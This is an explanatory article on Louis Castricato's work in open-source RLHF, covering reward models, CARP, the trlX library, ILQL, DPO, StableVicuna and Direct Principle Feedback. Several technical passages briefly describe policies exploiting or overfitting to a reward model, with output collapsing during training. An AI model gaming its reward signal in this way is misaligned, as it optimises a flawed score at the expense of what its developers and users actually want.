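# Louis Castricato on open-source RLHF and open alignment tools

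## How preference learning works, and Castricato's start in judging stories (2021–2022)

Louis Castricato is a machine-learning researcher who has worked since 2021 on fitting language models to human preferences, much of that time on software that anyone can download. He did research at EleutherAI, which coordinates its projects on a public Discord server. He then co-founded CarperAI, which released the training library trlX, and later the company SynthLabs. He mainly works on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. Large AI laboratories did most of the early work on RLHF. Nathan Lambert, who has built RLHF models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, introduced Castricato in Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF* as "probably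 the hidden star of RLHF in the open".

### The three stages of RLHF

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so it answers questions poorly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" correctly but then continues with text about executive orders, an internet gambling act and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training names George W. Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. OpenAI's InstructGPT work of 2022 established the standard recipe for this further training.

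Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model imitates example responses, about 10,000 of them in InstructGPT's case, and picks up the question-and-answer format.

Then comes the reward model. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one, which makes a preference pair. Engineers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it on many such pairs. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the two responses have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a person prefers the first is

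P(first preferred) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Scores of 2 and 1 imply a probability of about 0.73 that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. Scores of 12 and 11 imply the same probability, because only the difference counts. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, that loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if not, so errors shift the scores strongly towards the annotator's choice.

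*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the formula as a modelling assumption, and it is a fairly strong one. The formula places every response to a prompt on a single scale of quality, so it cannot distinguish two groups of annotators with opposite tastes from one undecided group.

In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses to new prompts. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring text more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and it learned from text similar to what the policy wrote at the start. Its scores become unreliable on text that is very different, so without a constraint the policy can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates.

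The usual remedy is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the form common in practice, which subtracts the penalty from the score itself:

reward = reward model's score − β × (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the starting model)

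If the policy has become ten times more likely than its starting model to write a certain response, and β is 0.1, that response's score drops by about 0.23. Raising β keeps the policy closer to its starting model but leaves it less room to increase its reward.

### Asking readers whether a story makes sense

This whole recipe depends on having a score, and qualities such as good storytelling are hard to score. Castricato started with storytelling, and his profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, still lists it as his interest.

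At Georgia Tech, Castricato worked on automated story generation, a field with few ways to measure whether a story is coherent. Standard automatic metrics reward resemblance to existing text, which penalizes good stories that are original. Readers can rate coherence, but they mean different things by the word. In *Fabula Entropy Indexing*, Castricato, Frazier and colleagues (2021) replaced the rating with true/false questions about the story that have no right answers. "Fabula" is the narratologists' term for the events of a story in the order they happened, which readers must infer from the telling. If a story is coherent, readers should infer much the same events and answer the questions alike, and if it isn't, they guess. The Fabula-Entropy Index measures their disagreement as entropy, which is zero when all readers agree and reaches its maximum of one bit when they split evenly.

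The index has two parts. One covers the order of events, for example a person who needed a bath and so went for a run. The other covers fixed facts about the story's world, for example a short character who hits their head on the top of a doorframe. For each part, the researchers took nine stories and made a damaged copy of each by shuffling plot points or having people swap adjectives and adverbs for their opposites. They recruited 180 participants, half for each part, and showed each person either intact or damaged stories. Average entropy was lower for the intact stories in both parts. The researchers ran no significance test, and they conceded that the measure of event order might be the weaker one because readers disagreed more about those plots even when they were intact.

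The method is expensive. Paid writers produced 10 to 15 questions per story before any reader saw one. *Automated Story Generation as Question-Answering* (2021) applied the index to 33 stories with seven questions each, or 231 questions for a single evaluation. A researcher comparing two finished systems can do this once, but reinforcement learning needs a new score for every piece of text the policy writes, which is too many for any panel of readers to provide.

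### CARP: scoring a passage against a critique

*Cut the CARP* (Matiana, Smith and colleagues, 2021) listed the Fabula-Entropy Index among the methods that rely too heavily on human raters to be used in an automated pipeline. The team released their alternative, CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing), from EleutherAI in October 2021. Castricato, the fourth of seven authors, ran the evaluation, designed the prompts and oversaw the project. Shahbuland Matiana built and trained the model, and Stella Biderman led the writing.

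The team trained CARP on comments that people had left on drafts of unpublished stories. The Story-Critique Dataset holds 1,378,696 critiques of more than 80,000 stories, each paired with the passage it discusses. The team masked any run of four or more words that a critique quoted from its passage, and replaced names with generic ones. This protected the writers and stopped the model from matching critiques to passages by their shared words. The team also dropped about 75,000 pairs whose critiques were too short to be useful, such as "lol" and "good".

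CARP was trained with contrastive learning, which OpenAI's CLIP had applied to images and captions. It has two text encoders, one for passages and one for critiques, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers. Training compares every passage with every critique in a batch of 2,048 pairs, then adjusts both encoders so that each passage's embedding lies close to that of its own critique and far from the other 2,047. After training, anyone can write a remark such as "This is really exciting" and measure how close its embedding is to that of a new passage. The team paraphrased each remark four ways and averaged the results.

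This data contains no preference pairs, because nobody compared two passages and chose one. A CARP score measures how well a remark fits a passage, and the user sets the standard by choosing the remark.

The team trained models of 58 million, 252 million and 715 million parameters. The smallest matched held-out passages and critiques with 14.2% accuracy, and the largest with 17.6%. These figures look low partly because many critiques, such as "I think you can cut this", would suit many different passages.

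In the comparison with human readers, 200 participants each read three of seven short stories and picked the reviews that fitted from a list of nine, including "This kind of drags on" and "Could use more visual imagery". Their votes gave a distribution over the nine reviews for each story, and models were tested on how closely their scores matched it. CARP was compared with three versions of GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. One had been fine-tuned on the same critiques as CARP, one was given a prompt with sample critiques, and one was given a multiple-choice quiz. CARP matched the readers more closely than all three, and larger versions of CARP did better. The largest reached a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the human distribution on some stories, where 1 is a perfect match. The fine-tuned GPT-J did worst of the three although it had seen the same data as CARP, which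 suggests that the gain came from the contrastive method.

Seven stories can establish very little beyond that. The human data are solid, with about 85 readings per story, but each model has only seven results, so one odd story could change the ranking. The researchers' colleagues supplied the stories, and the researchers wrote the nine reviews themselves. Matiana and colleagues also suggested that performance rose at least linearly with model size, but three models and seven stories are weak evidence for that. Castricato was more careful in the Interconnects interview, where he said the team had claimed agreement with human preferences only on a "very very carefully created test set" and on a slightly larger one.

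Outsiders could not inspect the evaluator's training data or use it to run a bigger test. An early version of the paper promised to release the dataset, but the final version left the decision to the sites that hosted the stories. The sites and writers had good reasons for caution, since both wanted to stay anonymous and the writers did not want the full text of their work made public. Once the details were settled, researchers would apply for access through an anonymous email address.

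In the same interview, Castricato recalled *Cut the CARP* as the first paper on "critiques and revisions", and later as the first or second. That is half right, because the paper uses critiques but has no revisions. Critique and revision, as he later used it to make training data, means criticising a response and then rewriting it to meet the criticism. CARP only scores existing passages against existing critiques, and its dataset pairs passages with comments but includes no rewritten passages. He also recalled about a million stories and a rank correlation with human judgments, whereas the paper has some 80,000 stories and reports cosine similarity and KL divergence. His remark that he was at first keen on critiques only for evaluation does match the paper.

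### From evaluator to training signal

A year later, in *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) used the evaluator, CARP, in place of a reward model trained on preference pairs. They kept the rest of the RLHF procedure more or less the same.

They began with GPT-2, a small model with 750 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on five-sentence stories about everyday events. For each training example, the model received the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of a story it had not seen and wrote up to 60 more. CARP scored the continuation against a criterion stated in words. PPO then updated the model's last two layers, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each run took about an hour on one GPU and produced a model for only one criterion, so a user who wanted both sad stories and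 funny ones needed two models.

Training with plain CARP gave inconsistent results. For some criteria the policy exploited the score and its output collapsed, and for others it learned nothing. The researchers attributed this to the scores, which clustered in the middle of the range and gave PPO little signal for distinguishing good continuations from bad ones.

Their fix, CARP CoOp, replaced free-form criteria with a few clearly distinct categories. They clustered the critique embeddings automatically, which produced 91 clusters and left half the critiques unassigned. They labelled the clusters by hand, merged duplicates and chose six that lay well apart. Then they trained CARP to sort passages into these six, using 1,000 examples for each. This version replaces the written critique with a prompt made of learned numbers, a technique called Context Optimization (hence "CoOp"). The policy's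 reward became the probability that the model assigned to the desired category. A second version classified the main character as good, neutral or evil, and was trained on examples that GPT-J had written and labelled.

In the human test, 25 participants each read 44 story segments and chose the label that best fitted each one. The two outside competitors were GPT-NeoX-20B and GeDi. GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's open model with 20 billion parameters, received the criterion in its prompt. GeDi steers a language model by using a second model to adjust its next-word probabilities. The scores are the share of readings in which participants picked the intended label.

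| Criterion | GeDi | GPT-NeoX-20B | Plain CARP | CARP CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic or style (six labels) | 0.371 | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.615 |
| Character's morals (three labels) | 0.561 | 0.460 | 0.506 | 0.675 |

CARP CoOp led on both, with a model less than a twentieth the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. Plain CARP did less well, and fell behind GeDi on characters' morals. GPT-NeoX-20B won on one topic, religion. The 1,100 readings were spread over 36 combinations of model and label, or about 30 each, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one topic.

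Participants were asked what a story was about, not which story was better, although the abstract describes the CARP CoOp stories as "preferred" to those of the larger model. A passage can be recognizably about its topic and still be bad, as with the sample for "imagery", in which a creature's glow is "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness". Castricato and colleagues also noted that they had picked the six cleanest categories, so the topic result is something of an upper bound.

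The old problem with the data became more serious because CARP's biases could now pass into the models it trained. The researchers wrote that in early experiments the model often confused extreme violence with humour. The Story-Critique Dataset was still closed, now for licensing reasons, and they acknowledged that this made such biases harder to examine. The software was easier to share. The researchers had run the reinforcement learning on TRL, an existing open library, and Castricato and Alexander Havrilla's fork of it grew into trlX.

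## CarperAI and the trlX library (2022–2023)

Castricato had tried PPO on his critique work in 2021 and found no usable software for it. He told Interconnects that TRL, the open library he turned to, was buggy and that its developers had stopped maintaining it. He and Havrilla forked it to add support for DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for spreading training over many GPUs, and meant to merge their changes back. Then they decided that engineers at a company or a lab would need a different design, so they rewrote the whole library. They designed the new version, trlX, around EleutherAI's GPU cluster and expected that other organisations could then deploy it on theirs.

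CarperAI grew out of this work in 2022, but accounts differ on who it belonged to. It introduced itself as the newest lab within EleutherAI. EleutherAI counted Castricato among the researchers who had left to start their own organisations, and one of the lab's partners called it a subsidiary of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Castricato said the lab began at EleutherAI and soon joined Stability AI. He led the CarperAI team and was also head of language models at Stability AI, according to the biography in his one-page talk abstract, *trlX* (Castricato, 2023). He returned to EleutherAI in the summer of 2023 because he missed writing code.

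### The open model that CarperAI promised

In October 2022, a week after releasing trlX, CarperAI announced that it would train and publish a language model that follows instructions, like OpenAI's InstructGPT. EleutherAI and a startup called Multi would train the model. Scale AI, which sells data annotation, and Humanloop, which made software for adapting models to feedback, would collect the human judgments, and Hugging Face would host the result. Humanloop's chief executive, Habib, wrote in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT* that the model would have 70 billion parameters and be trained from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer. It would also be "chinchilla-optimal", meaning that the amount of training text would suit the model's size. The term comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla, which also had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4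 trillion tokens.

CarperAI gave two reasons for openness. Existing instruction-following models were unreleased or available only through their owners' interfaces, which limited their value to academics, hobbyists and smaller companies. The lab also regarded RLHF as a safety measure, and wrote that it "dramatically reduces" risks such as misinformation and social bias. These reasons are somewhat in tension, because anyone who can download a model can also train the safer behaviour out of it. In TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models*, Will McKeon-White, an analyst at Forrester, said open release was an effective way to find more testers, but that such projects need oversight and administration to keep bad actors from misusing the models. CarperAI proposed no such measures in its announcement.

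The 70-billion-parameter model announced in October 2022 seems never to have been released. In June 2026, CarperAI's Hugging Face page listed 14 models. The ten most recently updated did not include it, and the other four had not changed since 2022, too soon after the announcement for a model of that size. There seems to be no public record of a release elsewhere.

### Fitting PPO into limited memory

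CarperAI delivered trlX, which a programmer uses by giving it the name of a model and either a function that scores text or a dataset with scores attached. In a toy example from CarperAI's online guide to the library, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the function counts how often the word "cats" appears. trlX can use a scoring function to run PPO, an online method that trains on text the model writes during training. If given a scored dataset instead, it can run Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), an offline method that trains only on the text supplied.

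The fullest account of the library is *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), a December 2023 conference paper with Castricato as the last of ten authors. PPO has to hold several large models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty, and the reward model. It is also slow because the policy must generate its responses, called rollouts, one token at a time, which can take up to ten times as long as a training step. trlX therefore lets users set separate batch sizes for generating responses and for training on them, so each can run at a size that suits it.

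To save memory, trlX uses a design called Hydra, in which the policy, the reference model and the value network (which predicts the reward still to come) share one frozen copy of the lower layers and have separate upper layers. Havrilla and colleagues tested this by training models of 125 million to 20 billion parameters to write text with a desired sentiment. They could freeze about half the layers without lowering the best reward, which saved nearly 50% of the memory for the larger models. Freezing all but two layers reduced reward, especially in the larger models. Freezing also kept the policy closer to its starting point, and in some cases the team could drop the KL penalty.

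Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters to train by freezing each weight matrix and adding the product of two much thinner matrices, which are the only part trained. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the thinnest possible LoRA adapter for it holds 8,192. With adapters that thin, training a model of 6.9 billion parameters changed only 0.03% of the parameters, needed a third of the memory and still reached the maximum reward on the sentiment task. That task is easy, though, and harder ones may need more trained parameters.

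These savings do not help when a model is too large for any single GPU. trlX can then split the work by giving each GPU a block of consecutive layers (pipeline parallelism), a slice of every matrix (tensor parallelism) or a stretch of the text (sequence parallelism). For models above 20 billion parameters, it uses NVIDIA's NeMo software to do this. Of the four open RLHF libraries the paper compares, only trlX offered efficient pipeline parallelism or any offline method.

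### How ILQL works

ILQL, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2022, trains on a fixed set of responses, each with a reward, so it needs no rollouts during training. CarperAI gave the preferred response in each pair a reward of +1 and the rejected one −1, so it didn't need a reward model either.

The method treats every token as a decision. Small extra output layers on the language model learn two estimates of the eventual reward: *Q*, for a particular next token, and *V*, for the text so far, before the next token is chosen. For each response in the data, training moves the *Q* of the last token towards the reward, and the *Q* of each earlier token towards the *V* of the text up to and including that token. Over many passes, this spreads credit for a good ending back to the tokens that led to it.

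*V* should reflect how well a response could still go if the next choices are good, so a plain average over the data would be too low. ILQL uses a lopsided loss that penalises *V* more for being below *Q* than for being above it. Suppose that half the responses with a certain beginning end in a token with a reward of +1, and the other half in one with a reward of −1. The average is 0, but if the loss gives a weight of 0.7 to errors below *Q* and 0.3 to errors above it, *V* converges to 0.4. Raising the first weight towards 1 would bring *V* closer to the best outcome in the data. The method is called implicit because it approximates the value of the best next token without comparing every token in the vocabulary, most of which never appear in that position in the data. A further penalty lowers *Q* for those unseen tokens.

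When the trained model writes, the two estimates adjust the language model's ordinary probabilities:

adjusted log-probability = language model's log-probability + β × (*Q* − *V*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one

With β at 1, the good token in the example gains 0.6 and the bad one loses 1.4. If the language model gave them equal probabilities, the good one is now about 7.4 times as likely as the bad one.

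Castricato likened this to GeDi, a steering method that his storytelling team had used as a baseline. He told Interconnects that ILQL would have become the standard method if it had appeared about a week after ChatGPT. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a later offline method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, became the standard instead. He thought the excitement about the two methods was very similar and that they fared differently mainly because of timing, though he granted that ILQL was less simple and had some problems with stability. DPO's simplicity probably mattered more than he allowed, because a DPO model is an ordinary language model that runs in any standard software. An ILQL model needs extra layers and its own generation code, which CarperAI had to write separately for each system trlX ran on.

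### What the experiments found

Havrilla and colleagues tested both methods by repeating two well-known RLHF studies with public data. The first was OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. The team fine-tuned models of up to 20 billion parameters on about 130,000 posts, trained a reward model on some 92,000 comparisons, and then ran PPO. They also trained ILQL models directly on the comparisons. Human annotators chose between each model's summary and one from the SFT model of the same size. Annotators preferred PPO's summary more than 70% of the time at 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. ILQL did slightly worse but used a fraction of the compute. Its summaries were noticeably shorter, but annotators still often preferred them to the SFT model's because they covered the key points better.

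The second task used Anthropic's dataset of helpful dialogue. PPO models with 160 million or more parameters won at least 60% of comparisons with the SFT model, as did ILQL. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 72% of held-out pairs. This may explain why ILQL learned better from +1 and −1 labels than from the reward model's scores, which sometimes ranked the rejected response higher. PPO overfitted to the reward model if training ran too long or the KL penalty was too weak, but ILQL was much less prone to this.

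Havrilla and colleagues concluded that their win rates were comparable to those of the original research. The comparison is loose because the OpenAI figure they plotted for summarisation measures a model against human-written summaries, while theirs measure a model against its own SFT version. The results still show that the software worked and that preference training helped even small models.

The team also ran the dialogue models on standard tests of knowledge and language. OpenAI had reported that InstructGPT lost some ability on such tests, a loss known as the alignment tax. These are the accuracies for the 20-billion-parameter model:

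| Test | Untuned | SFT | SFT, then PPO | PPO without SFT | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 0.259 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.227 | 0.251 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.720 | 0.505 | 0.529 | 0.618 | 0.709 |
| ARC Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 0.380 | 0.343 | 0.347 | 0.383 | 0.375 |

On TriviaQA, almost all of the drop in score came with SFT, and applying PPO directly to the untuned model lowered it little. The team blamed the tax mainly on SFT and stressed the need for good SFT data. The results fit that explanation, but SFT was also the stronger training. Its learning rate was at least six times as high, while PPO had a KL penalty and could change only eight layers. Some of the apparent loss of ability may also be a change of style. Scores fell most on the two tests that require an exact word or name, where a model that has learned to chat is at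 a disadvantage, and much less on multiple choice. Only the larger models could skip SFT, because the smaller ones could not raise their reward without it.

On smaller models, trlX was nearly as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, a rival library from Microsoft. It processed 2.0 samples per second per GPU against DeepSpeed-Chat's 2.1 for a model of 1.3 billion parameters, and 0.41 against 0.44 at 6.7 billion. The settings differed for larger models, where DeepSpeed-Chat used LoRA. At 30 billion, trlX processed 0.12 samples per second per GPU while training every parameter, against 0.14 for DeepSpeed-Chat. At around 60 billion, trlX was little more than half as fast (0.043 against 0.076), although it trained only half the parameters.

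### Scaling PPO, and for whom

Castricato told Interconnects that most of the lab's difficulties came from very large models. PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model typically required about 100 GPUs and many tricks to work at all. One was to warm up the value function by training it alone before updating the policy. PPO uses the value function to judge whether a response turned out better or worse than expected, so an inaccurate value function pushes the policy in wrong directions from the first step.

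Another problem was that trlX generated its rollouts with software that NVIDIA's training system was not built to work with. After each update, the new weights had to be sent over the network to the generation program while it was running. Castricato did not think his team or NVIDIA ever found an efficient way to do this. He also recalled that CPU work at one point took up something like 80% of the time.

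His main advice was to stop bad runs early. He said one can usually tell within three or four gradient steps whether a run is worth continuing, so a lab should launch perhaps 300 and kill 99% of them. In the trlX paper, early stopping instead means ending a good run before it overfits to the reward model. Few academic groups can launch 300 runs of a large model, so his approach favours organisations with a lot of hardware.

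In the same interview, Castricato said trlX was designed from the very beginning to be a "one stop shop for enterprises", meaning companies with a thousand GPUs and an engineering team. The stated aim in the 2022 announcement, however, was to democratise the technique for academics, hobbyists and small companies, and the trlX paper lists people with a single GPU first among its three groups of users. The release history in Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, suggests that the library broadened over time. Version 0.4 added LoRA, which cut memory use by about 30% in early tests, and an optimiser that saved another 15%. Outside contributors wrote some of the features that helped small users most.

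ChatGPT's arrival in November 2022 brought many such users at once. Interest in the trlX repository surged, and Castricato remembered people asking for help with a model of 400 million parameters while he was training one of 40 billion. He admitted that the lab was barely in a position to benefit. The lab did help explain RLHF to newcomers. Hugging Face published *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an introduction to the three training stages, on 9 December 2022. Lambert, who wrote it with Castricato and others, thought Castricato had supplied most of the information.

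### StableVicuna and OpenELM

CarperAI came closest to its promised model with StableVicuna, which Stability AI announced in April 2023 as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. It had 13 billion parameters rather than the promised 70 billion. Duy Phung of CarperAI trained it from an existing chatbot, Vicuna, rather than from scratch. Other researchers had made Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA. Stability AI did not mention Castricato in its acknowledgements.

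Phung followed the usual three stages. For SFT he used 161,443 messages from conversations written by OpenAssistant volunteers, plus 437,605 prompts and responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52,000 examples from an older OpenAI model. Most of the SFT responses therefore came from a closed company's models. He trained the reward model on about 517,000 preferences, two thirds of them from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and nearly all the rest from Anthropic. The last stage was PPO in trlX.

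StableVicuna was less open than the term "open source" suggests. CarperAI could not redistribute Meta's LLaMA weights, so it published only the difference between those weights and its own. Users had to apply to Meta for LLaMA and then add the difference to it. According to the model's documentation, CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B*, both sets of weights carried licences that ruled out commercial use. Meta also never disclosed LLaMA's training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry.

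Stability AI published benchmark results comparing the model with open chatbots of similar size, but nothing comparable on safety. CarperAI stated that it had not studied how the fine-tuning affected the model's behaviour or toxicity. This was a serious omission, because six months earlier the lab had presented reduced risk as a main reason for making such a model.

CarperAI also built OpenELM, a library that uses a language model to drive an evolutionary search for programs. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms change code at random, and most random changes break it. OpenELM follows an idea that OpenAI researchers published in 2022. It keeps an archive of the best program of each kind, for instance one for every height and width of a simulated walking robot. It picks a program, has a language model change it, then runs and scores the result. The new program enters the archive if it is the first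 of its kind or scores higher than the current one. CarperAI also released models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters that propose code edits, and a dataset of 10.7 million code changes from GitHub. Herbie Bradley led the work on OpenELM, and Castricato seems to have been involved as the lab's leader.

### What replaced trlX

Development of trlX slowed after Castricato left. According to Ecosyste.ms, nobody has pushed code to the repository since 8 January 2024, a month after the team presented the paper. The code is still available under a permissive licence.

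Hugging Face took over development of TRL, the neglected library that Castricato and Havrilla had forked, and added many of the same features as trlX. TRL outlasted trlX. By March 2026, when Hugging Face published *TRL v1.0*, TRL offered more than 75 training methods and had three million downloads a month. Hugging Face lists DPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as stable methods in TRL, but not PPO, though it is available. GRPO is an online method that compares several responses to the same prompt and has no value function to warm up.

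For very large models, other libraries do the job trlX was built for. In its comparison, Hugging Face acknowledges that TRL lacks built-in tensor parallelism, which trlX had through NeMo. It also reports runs of ByteDance's veRL on models with 671 billion parameters, and lists OpenRLHF, which spreads generation and training over many machines.

Rollouts are an even bigger burden than in 2023 because models now reason at length before they answer. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates that a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 3.7 hours on one high-end GPU to write 512 responses of 32,000 tokens each. All 16 open libraries in that survey run generation and training on separate groups of GPUs, with a store of finished responses between them. They also have working solutions to the problem that CarperAI could not solve. Most send new weights to the generating machines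 in 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, and veRL does it in about 20 milliseconds. But some responses come from a slightly outdated policy, so the libraries have to discard the oldest ones or correct for their age.

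## His case for open alignment, and the shift from PPO to DPO (2023–2024)

By early 2024, Castricato no longer thought PPO was worth most people's time. He told Interconnects that it could work extremely well for text, but made no sense for "random hackers", who lack the infrastructure and won't pay for it. He thought DPO gave them most of the benefit with a small fraction of the compute. Cost also mattered to his wider argument that people outside the large laboratories should decide how their models behave, since they can do so only if they can afford the training.

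### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as PPO, which is to maximise reward minus a KL penalty. That problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward / β), and rescales the results to add up to one. Rearranging the solution gives the reward that any policy implies:

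reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is impractical to compute because it involves every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the rest into the ordinary loss for reward models:

loss = −log σ(β × (*c* − *r*))

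Here *c* is the logarithm of the probability ratio for the chosen response, *r* is the same for the rejected one, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)). The policy itself serves as the reward model, and training needs no rollouts or value function.

Before training, both ratios are one, so the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5 and training makes the chosen response twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. The policy now implies a two-thirds probability that the annotator prefers the chosen response, and the loss falls to 0.41. Each pair affects the policy in proportion to the implied probability that the annotator prefers the rejected response, which has dropped from a half to a third. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting.

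The starting model never changes, so a user can compute its probabilities once and then remove it from memory. Castricato pointed out that DPO then needs about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, which hobbyists do on gaming GPUs.

### How far DPO gets

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising, dialogue and controlling sentiment, with models of up to six billion parameters. In a broader comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on each of five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher with all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points ahead in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 behind in truthfulness.

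On UltraFeedback, the best dataset, the average score rose from 56.8 to 61.0 with DPO and to 62.2 with PPO. DPO delivered more than three quarters of PPO's gain, much as Castricato said. But on data from the Stack Exchange forums, DPO gained nothing while PPO gained half a point. The choice of data mattered much more than the algorithm, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

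DPO also has a theoretical weakness, because its loss depends only on the two responses in each pair. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible responses. Annotators preferred the first to the second. They never saw the third, and the starting model never writes it. A policy that writes the third response 90% of the time can still minimise the DPO loss, but PPO's KL penalty rules that policy out.

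Open projects have since added online training after DPO. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports consistent gains from a final stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, give a more direct comparison from a Swiss project. They trained the same eight-billion-parameter SFT model in several ways and tested how well it followed instructions:

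| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RL | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RL, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

In online DPO, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a second model judges them, and the best and worst become the preference pair. The offline pairs came from a pool of 24 models. The online and offline versions used different judges, which may explain some of the difference between them, but the comparison suggests that much of PPO's advantage comes from training on the model's own current outputs, an advantage the DPO loss can share.

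The hardware divide that Castricato described remains. Online DPO took 24 supercomputer nodes for the released eight-billion-parameter model, including eight for the judge, and 144 for the 70-billion-parameter model. *WildTrace* (2026), by contrast, describes an offline DPO run on a seven-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. Offline training is also useful at the larger scale. Xu and colleagues ran offline DPO first on the 70-billion-parameter model because online DPO alone made its responses short and brittle.

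Castricato was also interested in Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad, for instance with a thumbs-up button, rather than from pairs. *KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than those of preference-based methods. Castricato and the paper's first author, Kawin Ethayarajh, were planning open datasets to explore the method's limits, perhaps with invented product data and sales as the signal. He thought hardly anyone had yet considered how to evaluate such training.

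### What a preference pair should teach

Castricato argued that the change from PPO to DPO should have changed the data. With PPO, preference pairs train a reward model, which has to tell good responses from bad ones. With DPO, the policy learns directly from the pairs, so the pairs should show what a better response looks like. He complained that data pipelines had not kept up, and proposed making pairs by revising bad responses to be better, or good ones to be worse.

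Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, offer some support. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. On UltraFeedback prompts, when they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen one from low quality to the best, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, rose from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5.

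But *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference tuning can succeed even when the chosen response is weak, because the model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The online runs for Apertus are consistent with this, since the model being trained wrote both responses.

Ivison and colleagues' results also count against Castricato's advice to think about DPO data "entirely differently", because their five datasets ranked in the same order under DPO as under PPO. His distinction may matter less when choosing a general dataset than when building one for a particular behaviour, as he did next.

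### Direct Principle Feedback

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues at EleutherAI (2024) worked on a common failure in which a model mentions a subject it was told to avoid. They called the forbidden subject the "pink elephant" and the permitted alternative the "grey elephant".

Their example is a chatbot that helps British students apply to British universities and has no current information about other universities. Its instructions forbid it to bring up American ones. In the bad response, it calls Stanford an amazing school and asks which undergraduate programmes interest the student. The critique would be that this response discusses an American university. In the good response, which is a revision of the bad one, the chatbot says that it cannot answer questions about American universities but will happily help with British ones.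 The two responses form a preference pair, with the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

Direct Principle Feedback (DPF) simplifies Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In Constitutional AI, a model critiques and revises responses, developers fine-tune it on the revisions, and a person or model then ranks newly generated responses for preference training. DPF skips the ranking and uses DPO to train on each original response and its revision, with the revision treated as the better of the two. This also lets developers control how the two responses differ.

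To build the dataset, the team had GPT-4 propose about 2,500 pairs of rivals, such as Nike and Adidas, and filtered them by hand. StableBeluga2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, planned and wrote conversations that drifted from the permitted subject to the forbidden one. It then critiqued and revised the last response. The team left the plan out of this step because the model tended to keep the forbidden subject when the plan was included. They also discarded conversations in which the subject came up too early or remained after the revision.

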